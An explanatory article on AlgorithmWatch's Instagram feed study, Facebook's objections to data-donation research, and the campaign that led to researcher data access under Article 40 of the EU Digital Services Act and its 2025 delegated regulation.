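# AlgorithmWatch and researchers' access to platform data under the EU Digital Services Act

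## The Instagram study that AlgorithmWatch ended under pressure from Facebook

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decision-making, the use of software to rank, sort or judge people or what they see. In 2020 and 2021 it studied how Instagram, which is owned by Facebook (now Meta), chooses the posts in users' feeds. AlgorithmWatch ended the study after Facebook objected. It then used the episode in a campaign to give researchers a legal right to data held by online platforms. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now includes that right.

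The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation on online intermediaries, did not exist when AlgorithmWatch began to study Instagram. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. These companies must deal with the systemic risks listed in Article 34, which include the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections or public health. In each member state, a national authority called the Digital Services Coordinator supervises compliance.

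### Three routes to platform data

The most convenient way for an outsider to get platform data is through an application programming interface (API), which passes structured data from a company to other people's software. The company decides what data to provide and can close the API at any time. Philip Kreißel, a researcher with the #ichbinhier campaign against hate speech, started monitoring Facebook in 2016. Using data on who commented on and liked comments, he showed that a minority of far-right users were responsible for much of the hate speech. Two years later Facebook blocked the API he relied on and, according to Kayser-Bril in *Left on Read*, refused his repeated requests to restore it. The company was reacting to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained personal information on more than 80 million people from a researcher with a Facebook app.

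Facebook also set up Social Science One, a partnership that promised selected academics some of its data. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* (2021) reported that even the partnership's defenders conceded Facebook took almost three years to begin sharing any. Data that a company supplies is also hard for outsiders to check. In September 2021, academics learned that data they had used from Facebook contained errors, and they lost thousands of hours of work.

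Scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages or apps without using such an interface, doesn't need the company's approval. But the company can block accounts that scrape, and Facebook's terms of service forbid it.

With data donation, users volunteer to share what a platform shows them, often through a browser add-on. The company cannot withhold this data without withholding the feed from its users. It can still act against the people involved, because add-ons read pages automatically and are therefore covered by the same clause in the terms of service as scrapers. Some researchers have avoided add-ons. Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University paid online workers to take screenshots of their phones at regular intervals. But add-ons remain in common use. *Scraping and situating social media data* (Fahner, 2026) presented one from the University of Amsterdam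 as a way around APIs that have become increasingly restricted over the past decade.

### How the add-on worked

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch told de Valk, in *AlgorithmWatch maps Instagram's political impact*, that Instagram offered no API for research and did not respond to requests for information about its algorithm. Nearly nine out of ten academic studies of social media dealt with Twitter, YouTube or Facebook, where data was easier to get.

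AlgorithmWatch built an add-on for the Firefox and Chrome browsers and launched the project on 3 March 2020. About 1,500 people installed the add-on before the project ended. Each volunteer followed a few accounts from AlgorithmWatch's list. At regular intervals, the add-on opened the volunteer's Instagram homepage, checked the top posts, usually twelve, and sent a record to a database whenever one came from a listed account. AlgorithmWatch separately collected everything the listed accounts published.

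A preference in the ranking can be inferred from the difference between these two collections. Suppose that a fifth of the posts from the listed accounts show bare skin. If the ranking is indifferent to skin, then about a fifth of the posts from those accounts that reach the top of followers' feeds should show it too. Schacht (2020), in *Undress or fail*, the method paper for the first study, turned this into a ratio:

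share of a type of post among posts shown ÷ share of that type among posts published

A value of 1 means no preference, and a value above 1 means that followers saw the type more often than its share of the published posts would predict. Google's image-recognition service sorted the pictures. Of 1,831 published posts, 244 (13.3%) carried labels such as "bikini" or "lingerie". Of 2,924 appearances in volunteers' feeds, 609 (20.8%) were of posts with such labels. Dividing 20.8 by 13.3 gives 1.56, or 56% more than expected. Posts that appeared in several scans were deliberately counted each time, because a ranking can favour a post by showing it repeatedly.

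### What the first study found

AlgorithmWatch and the European Data Journalism Network published the results in June 2020. The accounts belonged to people who used Instagram professionally, mostly in food, travel, fitness, fashion or beauty. In the published article, Kayser-Bril, in *Undress or fail*, reported that 21% of their posts showed women in bikinis or underwear or bare-chested men, while such posts made up 30% of what the volunteers saw from the same accounts. Posts with pictures of food or landscapes were about 60% less likely to be in the feeds. The article and the method paper give slightly different counts:

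| | Kayser-Bril's article | Schacht's method paper |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 26 | 31, of whom 26 sent data |
| Accounts | 37 | 46 selected, 41 analysed |
| Posts analysed | 1,737 | 1,831 |
| Women in underwear or bikinis | 54% more likely to appear | 56% more likely to appear |
| Bare-chested men | 28% more likely to appear | 35% more likely to appear |

The discrepancies are small, and both versions show differences in the same direction. The small sample is a bigger problem. Schacht found the differences statistically significant using a one-sided z-test for two proportions at the 5% level. But that test understates the uncertainty because it treats every appearance of a post as an independent observation. The appearances were not independent, since the add-on recorded only 549 different posts in the volunteers' feeds, many of them repeatedly, and a handful of volunteers supplied a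 large share of the data.

Schacht also noted that the ratio would rise above 1, even if Instagram had no preference, if the most active volunteers happened to follow the accounts that post the most skin. To check this, Schacht repeated the calculation for each volunteer with more than 30 donations, using only the accounts that volunteer followed. Most showed the same pattern as the whole group, but about a third did not. Large differences were usually towards more skin. Errors by the image-recognition service are less of a worry because the same software labelled both the published posts and those in the feeds.

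Even a reliable ratio would not show what caused the skew. If pictures with bare skin attract more likes, a ranking that favours posts with more likes will place them higher, even if it has no rule about clothing. Kayser-Bril pointed to a Facebook patent published in 2015 that describes an "engagement metric" for pictures. The metric can draw on the past behaviour of all users, not only the person whose feed it is, and the patent mentions the "state of undress" of people in a photo as a possible input. The patent shows that engineers considered such a metric, but not that Instagram ever used it. Facebook replied that Instagram ranks posts by the content and accounts a user has shown an interest in, "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear", which could be true even if the measured skew is real.

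Kayser-Bril conceded in the article that the results fell short of an audit and that definitive conclusions would always require Facebook's internal data. Later, in the interview with de Valk, Kayser-Bril somewhat overstated the finding, saying that a picture of a woman in a bikini was 54% more likely to appear than a picture of the same woman fully clothed. The study compared one type of post with all the posts from all the accounts, not two pictures of the same woman.

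### Politicians' posts in the Netherlands and Germany

AlgorithmWatch next used the add-on to study politics. Before the Dutch general election of March 2021, it worked with the broadcaster NOS, the data-journalism platform Pointer and the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, and asked each volunteer to follow three politicians. The partners wanted to know, among other things, whether Instagram rewarded extreme content or long captions. According to AlgorithmWatch's summary, they found that Instagram probably favoured pictures of faces and pushed down pictures that contained text, so a politician would reach more people with a selfie than with a written message about policy. Facebook denied this finding as well.

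The German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung repeated the exercise ahead of the federal election of 26 September 2021. Hundreds of volunteers sent data from 13 April to 13 July, and the newspaper found that posts by politicians of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) appeared, on average, much higher in their feeds than posts by politicians of other parties. AlgorithmWatch reported these results in *Instagram algorithm* but warned against reading them as proof that Instagram favours the far right. The volunteers might have been more interested in such posts, which AlgorithmWatch thought very unlikely, or AfD politicians might have been better at posting pictures of faces, which the ranking seemed to reward.

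The Dutch study had found no advantage for the far right, but it covered few far-right politicians, and a couple of very large, very active accounts dominated that group. Süddeutsche Zeitung used a better design that avoided this problem by following the same number of accounts for each party, but its data ended halfway through the campaign because the add-on stopped operating.

The add-on used in all of this work collected data only from the desktop version of Instagram, while most people use the service on a phone. Kayser-Bril said that AlgorithmWatch did not know whether the ranking was the same on both. The add-on also did not collect Stories, the posts that disappear after 24 hours, although much of the activity on Instagram had moved to them.

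### Facebook's objections

For the first year, Facebook criticized the quality of the research. When AlgorithmWatch asked for comment before publication, on 28 May 2020, the company called the study "flawed in a number of ways". On 2 March 2021 it wrote that it had found "a number of issues" with the methodology. It did not specify the problems either time, according to AlgorithmWatch, although Schacht's paper had described several weaknesses that Facebook could have cited.

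In early May 2021 Facebook asked for a meeting, where it raised a different complaint. It told AlgorithmWatch that the project breached its terms of service, which bar anyone from collecting data from its products "using automated means". AlgorithmWatch answered that the add-on gathered only what Facebook had itself displayed to the volunteers, who were looking at their own feeds and chose to share them. This is persuasive as an argument about fairness but weaker as a reading of the clause, which restricts how people collect data and makes no exception for data they are entitled to see. AlgorithmWatch's more far-reaching point was that Facebook can change its terms with 30 days' notice, so it could prohibit any method of outside analysis that it came to dislike.

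Facebook's other argument was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Volunteers' feeds consisted of pictures from other people, who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data immediately, and that anyone could confirm this in the public source code. Immediate deletion meant that the organisation was not building up a store of strangers' photos, but it did not quite settle the legal question, since the GDPR also covers collecting and transmitting personal data, however briefly anyone keeps it. Consent is only one of several grounds on which the GDPR allows an organisation to process such data, so the lack of it did not by itself make the project unlawful. The project ended before a court could rule on either of Facebook's arguments.

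Accounts differ on what Facebook said would happen next. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said it would have to "mov[e] to more formal engagement" unless the organisation resolved the matter on Facebook's terms. AlgorithmWatch took this as a thinly veiled threat of legal action. On 13 July 2021, it decided to end the project and delete the data it had collected, leaving only fully anonymised versions with its media partners. It explained that an organisation of its size could not risk going to court against a company worth a trillion dollars.

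Facebook rejected this account. "We did not threaten to sue them," it said in a statement quoted in full in Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook*. The company said it had contacted AlgorithmWatch several times so that the organisation could comply with the terms and continue its research, and that it did the same with other groups whose practices raised similar concerns. It also said it worked with hundreds of research groups and gave them datasets and APIs.

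The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. AlgorithmWatch never quoted Facebook as using the word "sue", and Facebook did not address the phrase about formal engagement in its statement. A company can truthfully deny threatening a lawsuit even if it used words that a small organisation's lawyers would have to treat as a warning of one. Facebook's offer to let the research continue is harder to believe, because its terms banned all automated collection and Instagram had no research API, which left the study no obvious way to comply and continue. AlgorithmWatch also did not accept data from Facebook as a substitute. In December 2019, days before a British general election, almost half of the British advertisements in Facebook's public Ad Library had disappeared.

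### New York University's Ad Observatory

AlgorithmWatch kept quiet about the shutdown for about a month. It went public in August 2021, after Facebook had acted against a better-known project with a very similar design, the Ad Observatory at New York University (NYU). The Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook, using an add-on that thousands of volunteers had installed to copy the ads they saw. Facebook gave researchers some advertising data of its own, but Laura Edelson, one of the project's leaders, said the company refused to reveal what the team most needed to know, which was how advertisers had targeted the ads at particular users.

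Facebook had warned the researchers in October 2020 that they were breaching its terms. On 3 August 2021 it disabled their personal accounts, their pages and their access to the platform. Edelson said this also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got data through the project. Facebook's announcement, *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021), called the add-on unauthorised scraping and said the company had acted in line with its privacy programme under an order of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The order came out of a $5 billion settlement over earlier privacy breaches.

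The researchers replied that the add-on was built to avoid collecting names, user ID numbers and lists of friends. CJR noted that, by Facebook's own account, most of the "users" whose information the add-on took without consent were advertisers. Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist and legal scholar at Princeton, said the order restricted what Facebook shared with others and did not stop users from volunteering information about what they saw.

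Two days after the ban, Samuel Levine, the acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that it was inaccurate to suggest the order had required the ban, as the company had since acknowledged. Levine said the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and he hoped that Facebook was not invoking privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". Facebook's fallback argument, given to the magazine Wired, was that the order obliged it to run a comprehensive privacy programme, which the researchers had breached. But Facebook had written the programme's rules itself, and on Levine's reading it could add an exception to them.

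The letter helped AlgorithmWatch's case in public more than it would have in court, because it concerned an American order that had no bearing on whether a German organisation had complied with the GDPR. Levine also wrote that the FTC had no role in resolving individual disputes between Facebook and third parties, so the letter did not oblige the company to restore the accounts. The NYU team's lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to add a formal exception for research to its terms of service, which would still have left the decision with the company (*Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts*). On 1 September 2021, AlgorithmWatch addressed an open letter to the lawmakers negotiating the DSA.

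## The campaign for a legal right to data and what Article 40 granted

AlgorithmWatch had been campaigning for a legal right to platform data for more than a year before its open letter of September 2021. In June 2020, its Governing Platforms project published a study of how other industries share data with researchers. The study responded to Facebook's claim that the GDPR had delayed Social Science One, its partnership with selected academics, which was running nearly two years late by February 2020. AlgorithmWatch saw this explanation as an apparent attempt to thwart outside scrutiny.

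In *Operationalizing Research Access in Platform Governance* (2020), Jef Ausloos, Paddy Leerssen and Pim ten Thije looked at two sectors that had already dealt with the main obstacles. In environmental protection, companies have strong incentives to oppose and obstruct transparency about themselves, so EU law requires large polluters to report their emissions to national and European authorities. In medical research, where data may be traceable to individual patients, Finland created Findata, which gives researchers access to health data under safeguards that comply with data protection law.

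Findata, which gives researchers access to Finnish health records, is the better reply to Facebook's argument that the GDPR prevents it from sharing data. Health records are at least as sensitive as most of what people do on Instagram, and the GDPR applies in Finland too, so it cannot be a general bar to sharing personal data with researchers. A legal duty to share would also make it easier for platforms to justify sharing under the GDPR, which allows companies to process personal data when a law requires it. The comparison with polluters is looser, because a factory can report tonnes of a chemical on a standard form, but there is no standard unit for what a ranking algorithm does to a feed. The paper recommended that an independent EU body act as an intermediary between companies and researchers, check the data and prepare it for release.

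AlgorithmWatch turned these ideas into demands in a joint paper, *Putting Meaningful Transparency at the Heart of the Digital Services Act*, which 24 organisations and 17 academics signed. The signatories wanted binding rules on who could get which data from dominant platforms. They wanted these rules based on a platform's technical functions, such as ranking posts or targeting advertisements, rather than on types of harm such as disinformation, which they considered ambiguous and politically charged. An EU institution would rule on platforms' claims of confidentiality and periodically audit what they disclosed. Researchers would work with detailed data only inside a closed virtual environment controlled by this institution. The signatories cited Cambridge Analytica as a warning that misuse by researchers would discredit the whole system.

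### Article 31 of the Commission's draft

The European Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020. Under Article 31 of the draft, national authorities or the Commission could order a very large platform to give researchers confidential access to its data. In *Platform research access in Article 31 of the Digital Services Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2021), Leerssen called it the first legislation of its kind that he knew of.

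The draft had no intermediary institution. Researchers could not apply for data themselves and had to hope that a regulator would request it for them. They also had to study systemic risks, have a proven record of expertise and be affiliated with an academic institution. The last requirement ruled out AlgorithmWatch unless it found an academic partner. A platform could object if access would seriously endanger its security or expose confidential information, "in particular trade secrets".

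Brookings' *Platform data access is a lynchpin of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a commentary on the draft, explained the academics-only rule as a way to reduce the risk of privacy breaches and corporate espionage. The data might include Facebook posts meant only for family members or searches on a pornography site, which outsiders could use for blackmail or identity theft. But Brookings doubted that most academic researchers could keep out skilled hackers, and suggested central facilities like those of the US Census Bureau and France's Secure Data Access Center, where researchers work with sensitive records. With such a facility, it matters much less whether a researcher works for a university or a non-profit.

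Leerssen gave a more practical argument for the rule. Regulators can easily tell who is an academic, while almost anyone can set up a non-profit. Copyright lobbyists or financial analysts might apply under that label and crowd out research in the public interest, as commercial users have done with American public records laws. Regulators would find it hard to check the draft's requirement that researchers be independent of commercial interests. But Leerssen and his co-authors had also found that access in other sectors depended on the purpose of the research rather than on who was doing it. He thought the right answer depended on capacity, and that if regulators could handle only a few requests, it made sense to put universities first.

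The trade-secrets clause was harder to defend because it covered all "confidential information", and the purpose of the law was to give researchers information that platforms had not disclosed. Leerssen cited an argument by Mathias Vermeulen, who had also proposed amendments to Article 31, that the draft let independent auditors see trade secrets if they kept them confidential, so researchers who accepted the same conditions should be able to see them too. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, whereas researchers come from outside and intend to publish, but this difference is a reason to control what researchers publish rather than to withhold the data.

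### From the open letters to the deal of April 2022

The September 2021 letter, which the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 signed and published in full, had the support of 35 organisations and 6,126 individuals. The signatories asked members of the European Parliament and the governments of the member states, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, to stop platforms from using their terms of service against people who investigate them. They also wanted Article 31 to name civil society organisations and journalists. Six days later Leerssen pointed out that the draft would not have helped AlgorithmWatch or New York University in their disputes with Facebook, because it created a right to request data but left the terms of service unchanged.

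AlgorithmWatch and the campaign group Global Witness sent another letter on 26 November to the Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, which was preparing the Parliament's version of the law. Twenty-nine organisations and 22 researchers signed it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Holding platforms accountable* (2021), the signatories demanded access for vetted civil society organisations and the removal of the trade-secrets exemption, and warned lawmakers not to trade one for the other. Neither demand dealt with journalists or terms of service.

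The committee adopted both changes on 14 December, and the full Parliament approved its position on 20 January 2022. AlgorithmWatch's *EU Parliament approves its negotiating position on the DSA* noted that nobody had made a last-minute attempt to alter the committee's version of Article 31. But the Council wanted to keep the trade-secrets exemption and set stricter conditions for researchers. The Commission also held to its draft. AlgorithmWatch's *Platforms oppressing public interest research* reported that Patrick Breyer, a member of the Parliament, had asked the Commission about the Instagram case, and Commissioner Thierry Breton had replied that vetted researchers must have academic affiliations.

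The three institutions settled their differences in trilogues, the closed negotiations that usually precede the adoption of an EU law. AlgorithmWatch's *Priorities for the Digital Services Act Trilogues* (2022), a position paper published in March, defended the Parliament's two amendments and again called for an independent intermediary. It also raised terms of service again, asking for legal clarity on data donation so that platforms could not shut down research that respected privacy.

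Negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 23 April. In *The Digital Services Act*, published a few days later, AlgorithmWatch welcomed reports that civil society would get access but could not yet tell what had happened to the trade-secrets exemption. According to Global Witness' *Brussels takes on Big Tech*, the last session took nearly 16 hours, and the public did not see the text for another 53 days. The Parliament passed the law on 5 July by 539 votes to 54, with 30 abstentions (European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022)).

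### How Article 40 works

Draft Article 31 became Article 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Article 40 creates one right of access to non-public data and another to public data.

Paragraph 4 covers non-public data. When the coordinator of establishment sends a reasoned request, a very large platform must give vetted researchers access within the period the request specifies. The research must contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU and to assessing what platforms do about them. Paragraph 4 does not list types of data, but recital 97 includes an example: researchers could ask how many people viewed a piece of content before the platform removed it. Recitals are numbered explanations at the start of the law that guide courts but create no rights by themselves.

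Researchers can now start the process themselves. Under paragraph 8, the coordinator must grant them vetted status for a specific project if they show that they:

- are affiliated with a research organisation;
- are independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
- can keep the data secure and confidential;
- need the data they ask for, in proportion to the purpose of the research;
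- will use it only for the purposes in paragraph 4;
- will publish their results free of charge.

The draft's requirement of proven expertise is gone.

Under paragraphs 5 and 6, a platform has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change a request. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. It must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. The Commission settled further details in a delegated act in 2025.

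Paragraph 12 covers data that is already publicly accessible on the platform's interface. Examples in Recital 98 include the numbers of reactions, shares and comments on public pages. Researchers request this data directly from the platform, not through a coordinator, and the platform must provide it without undue delay, in real time where technically possible. Researchers must meet the conditions on commercial independence, funding, security and necessity, but they do not have to belong to a research organisation.

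### The demands compared with the final text

| Demand | What the law provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty to share data | Very large platforms must give access | Met |
| Access for civil society researchers | Yes, but for non-public data their organisation must do scientific research | Largely met |
| No trade-secrets exemption | Exemption kept, with the coordinator deciding | Refused, though softened |
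| EU intermediary institution | National coordinators handle requests | Refused |
| Secure environments for sensitive data | Possible where necessary, for example "data vaults" | Partly met |
| Duties based on platform functions, not harms | Research must concern systemic risks | Refused |
| Protection for scraping and data donation | A recital on public data | Mostly refused |
| Access for journalists | No explicit mention | Refused for non-public data, unclear for public data |

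Civil society groups' access to non-public data depends on whether they count as "research organisations". Article 40 uses the definition in a 2019 copyright directive, which covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose primary goal is research, or teaching that includes research. A group that does research to campaign might not fit that definition, but under Recital 97 the term may include civil society organisations "conducting scientific research with the primary goal of supporting their public interest mission". This describes AlgorithmWatch well, but each organisation still has to persuade a coordinator that its work is scientific.

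The trade-secrets exemption survived almost word for word. Global Witness called it a major loophole, but the final text limits how platforms can use it. A platform cannot refuse a request on its own authority, and its objection must offer an adequate alternative to meet the requirements of paragraph 6. Recital 97 adds that commercial interests "should not lead to a refusal" of data that the research needs. A coordinator could therefore reject most objections based on trade secrets, if it were willing to do so against a large company with good lawyers.

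Without an intermediary institution, nobody has the specific task of checking the data before researchers get it. The 2020 recommendations had assigned this job to such an institution, and the errors that academics found in Facebook's data in 2021 showed why it mattered. Article 40 allows the Commission's detailed rules to include "independent advisory mechanisms". In its *Submission to European Commission Delegated Act on DSA Article 40 Data Access* (2023), the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office was still asking for an independent advisory body with its own legal personality and budget.

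Many projects can fit within the restriction to systemic risks, because the category includes damage to fundamental rights. Leerssen nevertheless asked why lawmakers had not allowed scientific research in general. In his view, the draft treated researchers mainly as unpaid help for regulators. *Why access rights to platform data for researchers restrict, not promote, academic freedom* (2024), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, makes a related criticism of the final law. It argues that a right that narrowly defines what people may study with the data raises questions about academic freedom.

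The most useful passage on scraping is recital 98, which states that platforms "should not prevent" qualified researchers from using publicly accessible data. A researcher could argue that a ban on scraping public pages breaches this principle. But paragraph 12 only obliges platforms to give access and does not prohibit any clause in their terms of service.

AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study compared what selected accounts published with what their followers saw. Paragraph 12 could cover posts on public accounts, but not what appeared in each volunteer's feed, which is not public. AlgorithmWatch would have to request that data under paragraph 4 or collect it again through data donation, which Article 40 does not mention. If Facebook objected to the add-on under its terms of service today, Article 40 would not give AlgorithmWatch a clear defence.

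Journalists gained less from Article 40 than civil society did. They cannot get non-public data unless they belong to, or work with, a research organisation. Paragraph 12 does not exclude them, but a reporter at a commercial newspaper may find it hard to show independence from commercial interests.

### How much credit AlgorithmWatch can claim

After the committee vote, AlgorithmWatch wrote in *DSA milestone* that its work had "made an impact". After the April deal, it attributed the expected opening to civil society to its own demands, "backed by significant support". The Greens/EFA group in the Parliament also listed access for non-profit organisations among its achievements, and called the deletion of the trade-secrets clause "a big Green success" in *DSA*, its analysis of the committee's text. Mozilla welcomed the Parliament's position on researcher access. *Advocating for Platform Data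 Access* (2022) describes academics' own work with policymakers on the same issue.

The Commission had put the right of access in its draft seven months before the Instagram study ended, so the end of that study did not prompt it. The 2020 study and recommendations came early enough to have influenced the draft. But the Commission left out the intermediary institution, which was central to AlgorithmWatch's design, and kept only the general idea of compulsory access. There were other reasons to make access compulsory. Social Science One's entire European advisory committee resigned in December 2020, saying the project had not achieved its goals.

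AlgorithmWatch has a better claim to credit for the change that admitted civil society. The Commission had defended the academics-only rule after the committee vote, so the pressure to drop it came from the Parliament, where AlgorithmWatch had concentrated its efforts. Greens/EFA cited the Instagram case as a reason access had become urgent. Breyer, who raised the case with the Commission, was also responsible for the civil liberties committee's opinion on the law. The case therefore reached people working on the text, though this does not prove it changed any votes. The November letter arrived only 18 days before the committee voted, and probably did more to strengthen existing support than to create it. The final wording, with its test of scientific research, is also close to an amendment Vermeulen had proposed.

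The campaign won on trade secrets in the Parliament but lost in the trilogues, during which Global Witness reported "staggering levels of tech industry lobbying". Civil society gained access but the trade secrets exemption stayed, much like the exchange that the November letter had warned against. Because the negotiations were closed, outsiders cannot tell whether the Parliament's negotiators gave up one demand to secure the other.

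## The procedure for non-public data and AlgorithmWatch's own requests

The right to non-public data was due to take effect on 17 February 2024, and AlgorithmWatch applied the same day. Together with AI Forensics, another European non-profit that investigates algorithms, it wanted Microsoft's data on election misinformation in Bing Chat, the chatbot in the company's search engine. The two organisations had already questioned the chatbot about the October 2023 elections in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland. According to AlgorithmWatch (2024), a third of the chatbot's answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, outdated candidates and invented scandals. AlgorithmWatch needed Microsoft's own records because these tests could not measure how many voters had received such answers or how well the company's countermeasures worked.

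The request could not proceed because neither the authority nor the rules were in place. AlgorithmWatch had warned that Germany might not appoint its Digital Services Coordinator until April. The Commission had not yet adopted the delegated act, the detailed rules on data access that the DSA empowers it to make. It published a draft in October 2024 and adopted the final version in July 2025. The act entered into force on 29 October 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* put the wait at 20 months. The organisation had wanted the data for the European Parliament election, which took place in June 2024.

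AlgorithmWatch also used the Commission's election guidelines, which recommend ways for very large platforms to reduce risks to elections, to make what it called an "Article 40(4)-style request". It mentioned the request when it announced a submission to the Commission in 2024, but did not report the outcome. Because the guidelines only make recommendations, a company could refuse such a request without breaching Article 40.

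AlgorithmWatch meanwhile continued testing chatbots from the outside. It reported that its research had substantially improved the safeguards against German-language election misinformation in Copilot (formerly Bing Chat), but that barriers to data access had greatly restricted its work on other chatbots.

### AlgorithmWatch's submissions and the final rules

AlgorithmWatch responded to both of the Commission's public consultations on the delegated act. In its 2023 *Call for Evidence*, it asked the Commission to admit a broad range of researchers, treat platforms' governance documents as data, vet platforms' requests for exemptions, secure reliable access to public data, protect independent research from abuse by platforms, and provide independent advice on applications. Its 2024 submission concentrated on the accuracy of data, the range of researchers and methods, and the powers of regulators.

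The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), comes closest to AlgorithmWatch's position on governance documents. Recital 13's examples of data researchers may request include data on content moderation systems, including records of changes to them, as well as users' engagement histories and the data behind personalised recommendations. When a platform claims that access would create a vulnerability, Article 12 requires coordinators to consider whether the platform has substantiated the claim, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the planned conditions of access would prevent it. Under recital 21, commercial considerations may change how a platform provides data but do not automatically justify a refusal.

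The Commission only partly addressed other points. A coordinator may consult independent experts but does not have to, and the regulation creates no permanent advisory body. Researchers can prove their affiliation through any legal association with a research organisation, not only a job there, but the Commission could not drop the affiliation requirement because the DSA imposes it. Platforms may not restrict standard analytical tools or add their own rules on storing and deleting data unless the coordinator has included such terms in the request, but this protects only researchers who already have approval.

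DSA Observatory's *Researcher access to platform data* pointed out that public data was outside the scope of the delegated act. However, Recital 13 lets researchers request such data through a coordinator if they can show, for example, that the version available elsewhere is unreliable. AlgorithmWatch had even less success on accuracy. The regulation adds no independent check on the data and only requires platforms to supply codebooks and other documentation, which can help researchers spot errors.

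According to DSA Observatory's *Three key points on the Delegated Act* (2024), the draft act already included the list of data types and the use of experts, so AlgorithmWatch's 2024 submission cannot have introduced them. AlgorithmWatch's 2023 submission came early enough to have had an influence, although other organisations also asked for independent advice.

### From application to data

AlgorithmWatch applied again in late October 2025, the week the new rules took effect. This time it wanted data from Google on AI Overviews, the AI-generated answers that appear above the usual links in search results. It feared that people who read these answers would stop visiting newspapers and other sources, which would lose the income they need to produce reliable information. Google had said that Overviews did not appear for news or politics, but in AlgorithmWatch's tests that September, several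 Overviews named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor months after he had left office.

AlgorithmWatch said it was asking how many people still visited websites after a search and how many stayed on Google to read the Overview. It linked the question to media pluralism and freedom of information, which are among the fundamental rights that Article 34 covers.

An applicant first has to work out what data exists. The delegated regulation requires every very large platform to publish a catalogue that describes its data and suggests conditions of access. The draft asked for an "overview of data inventory" with examples, and digitalpolicy.ie (2024) urged the Commission to require a list of all available datasets instead. The final text does not require a complete list, but it lets researchers request data not in the catalogue. Platforms began publishing catalogues in November 2025, so AlgorithmWatch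 probably applied without one. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) found that Google's catalogue links to existing datasets and APIs, so it might not have helped much, since AlgorithmWatch wanted internal figures.

Choosing the right data is difficult even when the question is simple. Google may show Overviews mainly for factual questions that people could answer from the results page anyway, so a low number of visits after those searches would not prove that the Overviews caused it. A/B tests, in which a company shows a feature to some users but not others and compares their behaviour, would provide better evidence. Recital 13 includes the results of such tests among its examples, but an outsider cannot know which tests Google has run.

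Next, the applicant uses the Commission's online portal to submit evidence that the project meets the conditions for vetted status. *Article 40 DSA*, guidance from the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, says researchers must apply separately for each platform, even within one project.

AlgorithmWatch sent its application to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German coordinator. Because Google has its EU seat in Ireland, the German authority can give only an initial assessment, and Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán makes the decision. Privacy should be less of an obstacle than in many other projects, because totals of searches and clicks could answer AlgorithmWatch's question without data on individuals. AlgorithmWatch still has to show that it qualifies as a research organisation.

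If Coimisiún na Meán approves the application, it sends Google a reasoned request that sets the dates and conditions of access. It can require a secure processing environment, in which researchers analyse the data but cannot copy it. If it rejects the application, it must give reasons. The delegated regulation offers rejected applicants no mediation or appeal, so they would have to rely on national law.

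Platforms have more options. Google could seek an amendment, for example by arguing that it does not have the figures or that they are trade secrets. If the regulator disagreed, Google could request mediation at its own expense. Under Article 13, an independent mediator works with the platform and the coordinator as the two parties, although AlgorithmWatch described coordinators as mediators between companies and researchers. The coordinator may decline mediation or invite the researchers to join it. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. A platform can also go to court, and a legal analysis on Mondaq pointed to appeal routes under Ireland's Broadcasting Act.

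| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator of establishment | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator of establishment | 15 days |
| Request mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator and begin | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
| Complete mediation | Coordinator and platform | Up to 40 working days |
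| Give access | Platform | By the date in the reasoned request |

A platform that used every step could therefore delay access until almost eight months after the application, even if the coordinator met all its deadlines and nobody went to court.

Researchers who get the data may use it only for the approved project. Coimisiún na Meán says they may not share it with peer reviewers, so a journal could not have the analysis checked against the original data. To add a team member, they must submit a new application.

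### No approvals by September 2026

Coimisiún na Meán was due to decide on the Google request around the end of February 2026, unless it extended the deadline. AlgorithmWatch has not announced an outcome.

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and common subjects were illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had yet obtained access. Victor Alamercery, a case handler in the Commission's DSA team, said the process was improving as guidance and peer support developed. The law firm Matheson expected the first Irish reasoned request soon, according to its guide *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services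 Act* (2026).

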